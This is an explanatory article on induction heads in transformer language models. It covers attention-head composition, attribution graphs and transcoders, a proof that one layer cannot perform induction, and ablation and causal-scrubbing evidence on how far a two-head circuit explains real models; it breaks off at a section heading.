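# Induction heads and in-context copying as a test of frozen-attention explanations

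## Attention heads, sparse features and attribution graphs

Induction heads are components of a language model that let it continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. For example, suppose the first sentence of a prompt is about how much the writer loved visiting Aunt Sally, and the second breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigate why the model does this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

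The model repeated "Sally" partly because the name appears earlier in the prompt, but "visiting" and "sad" also appear earlier, and the model repeated neither. A complete explanation has to cover how the name got from the first sentence to the end of the second, and how the model picked out that position among all the earlier ones. Attribution graphs, a leading method for explaining a single output of a model, usually show how the name was copied but not how its position was picked out. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to describe the calculations inside a neural network in terms a person can follow.

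### Tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that later work on attribution graphs adopted. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds a result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers wrote. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to store different information.

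After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

The two kinds of layer that write to the residual stream are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, and attention layers, which carry information from one position to another. At the second "Aunt", the residual stream initially contains no information about the first sentence. The model might favour common names for aunts based on the word "Aunt" alone, but anything specific to this prompt has to arrive through attention.

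### One attention head

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. Take one head at position *q*, and let $x_q$ be the residual stream there. The head multiplies $x_q$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It also multiplies the residual stream $x_k$ at every position *k* up to and including *q* by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get a key for each. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions:

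$$s_{qk} = (W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The score can be any number. A function called softmax then turns all the scores for position *q* into positive weights that add up to one:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. Suppose there are three positions, with scores of 5, 2 and 0. The weights are about 95 percent, 5 percent and less than 1 percent. If the second score rises to 5, the first weight drops to just under 50 percent, although its score has not changed. Each weight depends on all the scores, so a full account of why a head attends to one position would also include why it attends so little to the others.

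Finally the head multiplies each $x_k$ by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get a value, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$h_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, W_O W_V\, x_k$$

(Implementations also divide the score by a constant. And in many models the score depends directly on the positions of the two tokens: Kamath and colleagues point out that the widely used rotary position embeddings bring in positional information that the residual stream does not contain.)

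Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head separates cleanly into two parts. The QK circuit, given by the matrix $W_{QK}$, governs where the head attends, and the OV circuit, given by the product $W_O W_V$, governs what it moves from there. Once the attention pattern is given, the OV circuit is linear, so doubling the vector at the attended position doubles what the head moves. The attention score, which the QK circuit computes, is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies something at the query position by something at the key position.

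For the "Sally" prompt, the induction head's OV circuit takes the residual stream at "Sally" and raises the logit of "Sally" at the final position. Many heads copy this way. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads appeared to do a significant amount of copying, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV circuits. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah says that an induction head has the same OV circuit as any copying head and that the interesting part is the QK circuit.

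### Why features replaced neurons

Many neurons, the hidden units of the MLP layers, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model's output in terms of them, though they are the natural candidates. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

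Sparse dictionary learning tries to undo the mixing. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form. A small auxiliary network reads a vector of activations *h* from the model and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

where *f* never gives a negative result and $\tilde h'$ is an estimate of some target activations. The vector *z* is much longer than *h*, often 32 times or more, and training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero on any given token. Each entry is a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and at the output tokens it promotes, and many features turn out to match a concept with a name, such as "Sally" or "first name". The labels are human readings and can be too generous. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the work that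 introduced the current form of attribution graphs, counted among their "Michael Jordan" features one that is more active on the word "synergy".

Several groups questioned in 2026 whether learned features are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of a standard dictionary, and traced circuits directly on neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also describe neurons as sparse and predictable. Neurons may have seemed hard to interpret partly because researchers looked only at what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires both for the fourth Gospel's author and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. These inputs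 seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John". In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

The evidence on size is less favorable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, and the number matters more than the share to someone reading the resulting graph. All of this evidence concerns MLP layers, but induction depends on attention patterns, which a better choice of MLP unit does not explain.

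### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, the simplest sparse dictionary, reconstructs the activations it reads. A transcoder instead reads an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. This makes transcoders useful for tracing causes across an MLP, whose nonlinear neurons otherwise prevent any simple division of credit between earlier and later features.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

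$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of every layer so far:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders write to many layers so that explanations are shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model itself has Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another from layer to layer, the shorter graph hides this reinforcement.

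When the largest cross-layer transcoder (10 million features) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50 percent of prompts. The sample was fairly demanding because it was limited to tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph describes one output on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues add to the transcoder's estimates whatever they got wrong on that prompt, so that the calculation reproduces the original model's output exactly. The graph then has four kinds of node:

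- the tokens of the prompt
- the features active at each position
- the candidate output tokens
- error nodes, which hold the corrections

Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs, and they cannot be interpreted. They are tolerable in most of the published examples. On one prompt, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

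An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two, some of them straight along the residual stream and others through attention heads. If the source is a feature at position *k* that writes the vector $d_s$, and the target is a feature at position *q* that reads along the vector $e_t$, a route through a single head contributes $A_{qk}\,(e_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s)$ to $w_{s \to t}$. All the edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold, so the graph divides the credit for each feature completely.

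The division works because standard graphs hold the attention pattern and the normalization scaling factors fixed at the values the model computed on that prompt. Every $A_{qk}$ is then a constant and every edge is linear, but the graph does not show what produced the pattern.

Even a short prompt can yield a graph with millions of edges. An algorithm prunes those with little influence on the output, and researchers group similar features by hand. The resulting graph can be quite readable. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the graph shows a path from each of the last three words of the name to features that promote that word's initial in the right place, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Such a graph is a hypothesis about the model, which researchers test by suppressing a feature in the model itself and comparing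 the result with the prediction. Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence in the graph and the measured effect of removing the earlier feature.

Hanna and colleagues have released the method as an open library that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, and people can also use it on the website Neuronpedia without programming. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort from full decomposition to nearer-term safety work, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

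### Induction as an answer key

Explanations of neural networks are hard to grade because usually nobody knows the correct explanation. Ameisen and colleagues faced this problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but it left out how the model picked B. They could offer only a conjecture about that step, backed by a few interventions.

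Elhage and colleagues worked out a mechanism for induction in 2021 from the weights of small models, more than three years before *Circuit Tracing* and without learned features or transcoders. In their account, one head records at each position which token came just before, and a second head uses that record to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They checked the account on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

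An explanation of the output "Sally" can therefore be checked against the induction mechanism. It should trace the output to the earlier "Sally" and show that the "Aunt" before it matched the "Aunt" at the end of the prompt. An explanation with only the first part describes a copying head but omits what makes it an induction head. This standard is best supported for the models it came from, which had two attention layers and no MLPs. For a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku it is a minimum, since a larger model may also use other cues.

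## How two heads find and copy the next token

In the induction circuit, a previous-token head records at each position which token came before, and an induction head in a later layer uses this record. At the second "Aunt" in the "Sally" prompt, the induction head attends to the position right after the first "Aunt" and copies "Sally" from there.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as outputting, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if the current token is new. The correct output doesn't depend on which tokens usually go together, so a circuit that performs the task would continue "Aunt" with "Sally" or "zebra", depending only on which one followed "Aunt" last time.

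### The circuit on five tokens

A shortened prompt is enough to show every step: "Aunt", "Sally", "was", "sad", "Aunt". The model has to predict the sixth token.

The previous-token head acts first. At each position it attends one position back and adds what it reads there to the residual stream. It finds its target by position, whatever the tokens are. Let $u_k$ be the vector that position *k* starts with, which encodes only the token there, and let *P* be the head's OV matrix. If the head puts all its attention one position back, and no other head in the layer writes anything, the residual stream becomes

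$$x_k = u_k + P\,u_{k-1}$$

The second term is the shifted token, which stores the identity of the preceding token. Position 2 now holds "Sally" as its own token and "Aunt" as its shifted token.

Later heads need to read a position's own token and the shifted token separately, so *P* has to write the shifted token in different directions from those that encode the position's own token. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, did this when they wrote an induction circuit by hand into a model with random weights. They gave the current token and the shifted token a 64-dimensional subspace each, and set the induction heads to compute queries from the first and keys from the second. Before any training, these heads put 74 to 81 percent of their attention on the correct position in repeated sequences of random tokens.

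The induction head acts next. Its query at position 5 carries the current token, "Aunt", and its key at each position carries the shifted token. Suppose the attention score is 4 where the two are the same token and 0 everywhere else. Only position 2 has "Aunt" as its shifted token, so softmax gives it a weight of

$$A_{52} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 4} \approx \frac{54.6}{58.6} \approx 0.93$$

and each of the other four positions a weight of about 0.02. The head's OV circuit then reads each position's own token and adds 5 times the attention weight to that token's logit. "Sally" gains about 4.66.

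| Position | Token | Shifted token | Score | Attention weight | Added to the token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | none | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Sally | Aunt | 4 | 0.93 | 4.66 |
| 3 | was | Sally | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 4 | sad | was | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 5 | Aunt | sad | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

If these four words were the whole vocabulary and nothing else affected the logits, the model would predict "Sally" with about 97 percent probability.

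Induction therefore has a match path, in which a query and a key select a position, and a copy path, in which the OV circuit carries that position's content to the output. Both paths read from position 2, but the match path reads "Aunt" and the copy path reads "Sally". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, note that the attended token is "quite irrelevant" to calculating the attention pattern, although the output depends on it.

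Changing one word at a time separates the two paths. If "Ruth" replaces "Sally", all the scores and weights stay the same, and "Ruth" gains the 4.66. If "Uncle" replaces the first "Aunt", no shifted token matches the current token. All five scores are then 0, all five weights are 0.2, and every word in the prompt gains exactly 1. "Sally" is still there, and the OV circuit would still copy it, but the head no longer favors it over "was" or "sad". (Trained induction heads usually don't spread their attention like this. Elhage and colleagues found that when there is no match, the heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.)

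The numbers in the example suit a very short prompt. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with one match, a score of 4 would give the match only about 5 percent of the attention, because the 999 other positions would outweigh it. A score of 12, the average that Fittschen and colleagues set for matching tokens in their hand-built circuit, would give the match about 99 percent in the same idealized calculation.

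The example also has only one earlier "Aunt". With "Aunt", "Sally", "Aunt", "Ruth", "Aunt", the same circuit would split its attention evenly and add about 2.43 to the logits of both names. The task as Sanford and colleagues define it requires "Ruth", the more recent one, so a circuit that solves it also needs some preference for nearby positions. (*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of explicit constructions, mentions several variants of the task with slightly different solutions.)

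Matching on more than one token is another way to choose between two earlier occurrences of "Aunt". If the text has "my Aunt Sally" and "your Aunt Ruth" and ends in "my Aunt", the word "my" identifies "Sally" as the token to copy. Elhage and colleagues found two-layer models with a first-layer head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two attention layers are enough to match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

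### K-, Q- and V-composition

Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. A head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, so there are three ways to compose. In K-composition the earlier head's output goes into the later head's keys, in Q-composition into its queries, and in V-composition into its values.

The induction circuit uses K-composition. To see where it enters, substitute the two-part residual stream into the attention score from the previous section:

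$$s_{qk} = (u_q + P u_{q-1})^\top W_{QK}\,(u_k + P u_{k-1})$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, each of which compares a different pair of tokens:

- $u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k$ compares the current token with the candidate position's own token. There is no composition.
- $u_q^\top W_{QK} P\, u_{k-1}$ compares the current token with the candidate's shifted token. This is K-composition.
- $(P u_{q-1})^\top W_{QK}\, u_k$ compares the token before the current one with the candidate's own token. This is Q-composition.
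- $(P u_{q-1})^\top W_{QK} P\, u_{k-1}$ compares the two shifted tokens, using both.

If a head matched identical tokens through the first term, it would attend from the last "Aunt" to the first "Aunt" and copy "Aunt". Through the third term, it would attend to "sad" at position 4. Only the second term would make it attend to "Sally". In an induction head, the weights make this term large where the tokens are the same and keep the other three from outweighing it.

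V-composition changes what a head moves without changing its attention pattern. If the induction head still attended to position 2 but its values also came from the shifted token, it would copy "Aunt". The circuit gives the right answer only because the keys read the shifted token while the values read the position's own token.

If two V-composed heads have attention patterns $A^1$ and $A^2$ and OV matrices $W_{OV}^1$ and $W_{OV}^2$, they act together like a single head with pattern $A^2A^1$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in a row make a virtual head that attends two positions back. K- and Q-composition don't reduce to a single head, because the first head's output affects the second head's attention pattern through a query-key product followed by softmax.

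Some models also implement induction by Q-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream, which lets heads copy positions as well as tokens. On the five-token prompt, a duplicate-token head in the first layer would attend from the last "Aunt" to the first one and copy its position, 1. The induction head would form its query from that position shifted by one, so the query would match the key at position 2 and the head would copy "Sally".

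This circuit produces the same output, but its first head finds the earlier "Aunt" and stores the result at the end of the prompt. In the K-composition circuit, the information that decides the match is stored at "Sally" before the second "Aunt" appears. An explanation of a GPT-2-style model could therefore be correct without mentioning a previous-token head. Models with rotary position embeddings don't add position vectors to the residual stream, so they can't use this method directly.

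### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a model with a single attention layer, no earlier head has written a shifted token, so the residual stream at position *k* is just $u_k$ and only the first of the four terms above remains. The score between the last "Aunt" and "Sally" then depends only on those two words and possibly on the distance between them. It is the same whether "Aunt" or "Uncle" came before "Sally", but induction requires the score to differ between these cases.

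A one-layer model can still copy, but it does so with what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams instead. These are patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier A and a current B make C more likely. Each head stores a large table of them, and in most of them C is the same as A, so the head copies. For example, a head might have learned from training text that first names often follow "Aunt". It would then attend from "Aunt" to any earlier first name and raise that name's probability. On "Aunt Sally and cousin Ben met Aunt", it would promote "Ben" as well as "Sally", and on random tokens it would have no learned pattern to use.

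In one case, these patterns come close to induction. The models' tokenizer often encodes "Ralph" as one token after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and predict "alph". This works because the relation between the two encodings is the same in every text, so the model can store it in its weights.

The table also has systematic errors because no part of the head handles A, B and C together. The QK circuit handles A and B, and the OV circuit handles A and C. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

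Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with more heads or a better use of positions could get around this only by being very large. Let *h* be the number of heads, *m* the size of the vectors and *p* the number of bits in each number. To solve the induction task on all sequences of length *n*, a one-layer transformer needs a product *hmp* that grows at least in proportion to *n*. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant vector size and a number of bits proportional to log *n*. The one-layer result holds for any processing of each position before and after the attention layer, so adding MLPs wouldn't help.

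The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of *k* bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has the number *i* of one bit he would like to know. Together they write the sequence

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, \texttt{?}$$

in which Bob sets $e_i$ to "?" and all the other *e*'s to 0. The token that followed the earlier "?" is $f_i$, so a transformer that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob wants.

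At the last position, each head computes a weighted average over the whole sequence. In a one-layer model, the terms for Alice's positions depend only on her bits, and the terms for Bob's positions depend only on his number. Alice can therefore add up her terms and send Bob only the totals, which consist of one vector and one normalizing number for each head, roughly *hmp* bits altogether. Bob adds his terms and computes the answer. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so a message that always works must contain at least *k* bits, and *hmp* has to grow with the length of the list. The argument fails with two layers because the first layer can combine each $f_i$ with the $e_i$ before it, and Alice's terms then depend on Bob's number.

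The theorem sets a minimum size for each length, so it doesn't rule out a one-layer model that manages short sequences by brute force. Olsson and colleagues tested the more practical question of whether the missing ingredient is the shifted key. They trained one-layer models with "smeared" keys, in which each key is a mixture of the position's own key and the one before:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

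The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. In the experiments, one-layer models learned to make much use of a long context only if they had smeared keys. This suggests that the second layer in a normal model matters mainly because it makes shifted keys possible.

### Evidence in the weights

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on a trained model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Their first step was to find out which heads compose. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, they computed

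$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This composition score is high if the directions head 1 writes to are also directions that head 2's keys read from. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^2$, and the one for V-composition uses $W_{OV}^2$. They subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape, since two unrelated heads overlap a little by chance.

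Most pairs of heads scored below the random level. The only strong scores were for K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads.

Olah later reported that a bug had affected these scores. The code had multiplied the matrices in the wrong order, so it measured whether an induction head's query comes from the same subspace that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads do this, so the faulty measure detected them and excluded other kinds of composition. The corrected scores still show the link to the previous-token head. They also show that two of the induction heads read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is somewhat more complex than the two-head version.

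Even with correct code, the composition score is a rough measure because a few directions with large weights can dominate it, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights and measures only how far the two subspaces overlap. If the subspaces share some dimensions exactly and are otherwise at right angles, it equals the number of shared dimensions. In another two-layer model without MLPs, the projection kernel was high only between the strongest induction head and each of the two strongest previous-token heads. The composition score was high for just one of those two pairs and relatively large for many unrelated pairs.

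V-composition needed a separate check because many weak virtual heads might matter together even if none matters alone. Elhage and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and the paths through two heads in a row removed. The model's predictions changed little. The fixed patterns already contained the effects of K- and Q-composition, so, as they stress, the experiment gives no evidence about either.

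A high K-composition score shows that the induction head's keys read from the previous-token head. It doesn't show that the head matches identical tokens; the same score could belong to a head that avoids them. The second test looks at what the weights do to particular tokens. With $W_E$ for the matrix that turns tokens into their starting vectors and $W_U$ for the one that turns final vectors into logits, the two halves of the circuit are

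$$M_{match} = W_E^\top W_{QK}\, P\, W_E, \qquad M_{copy} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

$M_{match}$ and $M_{copy}$ are both tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry of $M_{match}$ in row *a* and column *b* is the score when the current token is *a* and the shifted token is *b*. In the five-token example, every diagonal entry is 4 in $M_{match}$ and 5 in $M_{copy}$, and all other entries are 0.

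Real tables can't have a perfect diagonal. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries, all computed through a head with perhaps 64 dimensions, so some different tokens must partly match. Elhage and colleagues summarized each table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens match one another, or raise one another's logits. Matching and copying should therefore both produce mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

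All of the induction heads in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. These heads were chosen for their high K-composition, but according to the paper this does not make the result circular, because the composition score measures only size. A large matrix can have negative eigenvalues as easily as positive ones, and the K-composition score has no bearing on the signs of the copying table's eigenvalues.

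Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but they don't prove it. For example, the two-token table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and describe a table with positive eigenvalues as copying "on average". *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses a more direct check. For each token, it tests whether the identical token gives the highest score through the path from the first head's OV circuit to the second head's QK circuit.

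These tables are valid only if a token's starting vector reaches the heads without passing through an MLP. Most language models have MLPs between the attention layers. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads from the weights of those models, and instead defined the heads in them by their behavior on repeated random tokens.

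## How much of real induction the two-head account explains

The two-head circuit can serve as a standard for checking explanations only to the extent that trained models use it. Most tests have used small models, often without MLPs. The basic mechanism holds up well in those models, but more heads and tokens take part than the simple account describes.

### A definition by behavior

Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if it does two things when a sequence of random tokens repeats. It attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Neither condition requires a second head, so a head that finds its position another way, such as through Q-composition in GPT-2, also qualifies. Finding an induction head in a large model therefore shows that the model performs induction there, but not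 that it uses the two-head circuit.

Each property has a score. For prefix matching, researchers measure how much of its attention a head puts on the correct earlier position. In the version that Ji-An and colleagues use, a head that always matches perfectly scores 1. Their copying score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the head's copying table:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

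The eigenvalue measure of copying is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and about 0 if positive and negative ones balance. Olsson and colleagues instead measured copying from the head's activity, and found that the two measures agree well in small models without MLPs.

A head can score high on prefix matching and low on copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes using the prefix-matching score alone, because earlier pruning experiments suggest that nearly all heads copy to some degree.

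### What happens without induction heads

The best-known evidence that induction heads matter comes from ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what the model loses. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. After an early stage of training, the difference was about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

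In small models without MLPs, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. Removing most other heads even increased it, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. Olsson and colleagues graded their whole body of evidence, including the ablations, as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
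|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

There were no ablations for the large models because a full set would have taken too much compute. Even in small models, MLPs make the results harder to interpret. Removing a head can shift an MLP neuron's usual input and break the neuron, even if the head had no meaningful role in what the neuron does. And if two heads do similar work, removing either one may have little effect.

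These grades also cover only how much induction heads contribute, whereas an answer key depends on how the heads find the right position. The main ablations could not test how they find it, because the ablations were "pattern-preserving". Olsson and colleagues removed a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but kept every attention pattern from the intact model. These ablations therefore give no evidence about the match path, and neither does the earlier experiment in which Elhage and colleagues fixed the patterns.

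### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the match path more directly in two-layer models without MLPs. Adam Scherlis described one set of experiments in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The team replaced a head's real attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the model's predictions remained. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token preserved 99 percent. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token of the text preserved about 65 percent, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 percent.

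Redwood then used causal scrubbing to examine a model with eight heads per layer. This method tests a claim about which parts of a calculation matter by giving all the other parts values from an unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model should predict as well as before.

The team first identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. It then selected tokens after which a simple induction rule predicts better, on average, than knowing which token usually comes next. On predictions after those tokens, the intact model had a loss of 0.160 (lower is better). When both induction heads received their outputs from an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The heads were therefore worth 0.053, and Redwood scored each hypothesis by how much of this it recovered:

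$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

where *L* is the loss after scrubbing. The score isn't a true fraction, since it can fall below zero or exceed 100 percent.

The simple hypothesis was the two-head account almost word for word:

- The induction heads' queries depend only on the current token's starting vector.
- Their keys depend only on what the previous-token head copies from one position back.
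- Their values depend only on the attended token's starting vector.

Redwood resampled all other inputs to the two heads, including the output of every other first-layer head. It also took the previous-token head's attention pattern from the unrelated text, to test whether variation in that pattern matters. With all three restrictions in place, the model recovered only 35 percent.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
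|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads keep their real attention | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Of those four, three act as if they attended only to the current token, and the fourth is scrubbed again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

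The copy path did well from the start, and the queries did worst. One likely reason is that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position, so they add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads learned to read the token with these additions. The simple hypothesis replaces these additions with material from another text, which produces a query that would never normally occur. Letting the other first-layer heads contribute raised the total from 35 to 62 percent.

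The next refinement let queries and keys use the last three tokens, so the heads could match on more than one token, and recovery rose to 76 percent.

Three first-layer heads needed separate treatment because they often attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which makes their attention patterns vary greatly from text to text. Since the copies are identical, the heads' output is nearly the same as if they attended only to the current token. When these heads and the previous-token head kept their real attention, the model recovered 91 percent. This supports a weaker claim, because it leaves unexplained what the four heads do. Redwood therefore made the three heads attend only to the current token and scrubbed the previous-token head again, and the model still recovered 86 percent.

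Part of the remaining gap came from the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". Adding a rough rule for such exceptions raised recovery to 89 percent.

The two-head account scored only 35 percent, but most of the refinements kept its basic idea and added routes by which the model learns what the current and preceding tokens are. Only the three-token window added tokens that the two-head account leaves out, and it raised the score by 14 points. The account therefore describes what the induction heads compare much better than it describes which components supply that information. Even this conclusion depends on the choice of test tokens, because the recovered share was lower when Redwood included all predictions.

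### Several heads for each role

The two-head account also gives each role to a single head, but trained models often don't. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models without MLPs on sequences of images and labels. Each sequence showed two images with random labels and then repeated one image, and the model had to give its label. This is the same task as continuing "Aunt" with "Sally", except that an image replaces "Aunt" and a label replaces "Sally".

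All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. When they kept only the strongest head and removed the other seven, accuracy was about 98 percent, much the same as when they removed only the strongest. Either the strongest head or the other seven together could therefore nearly solve the task. The first layer had three previous-token heads, each of which could support at least one of the strongest induction heads on its own.

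Each of the model's second-layer heads learned the task when it was the only one available, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to have helped mainly during training. Singh and colleagues warn that removing components one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss some that do perform the function being studied.

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the top induction head from each of eight small open models and measured how much worse the models became at completing repeated sequences. These heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. Removing them had a clearly larger effect than removing random heads in only three models. In GPT-2, performance improved slightly. In the model with the largest relative effect, the score on this task fell by only about 12 percent. A head can therefore have a near-perfect prefix-matching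 score without being essential, presumably because other heads perform the same function.

### MLPs in the same layer

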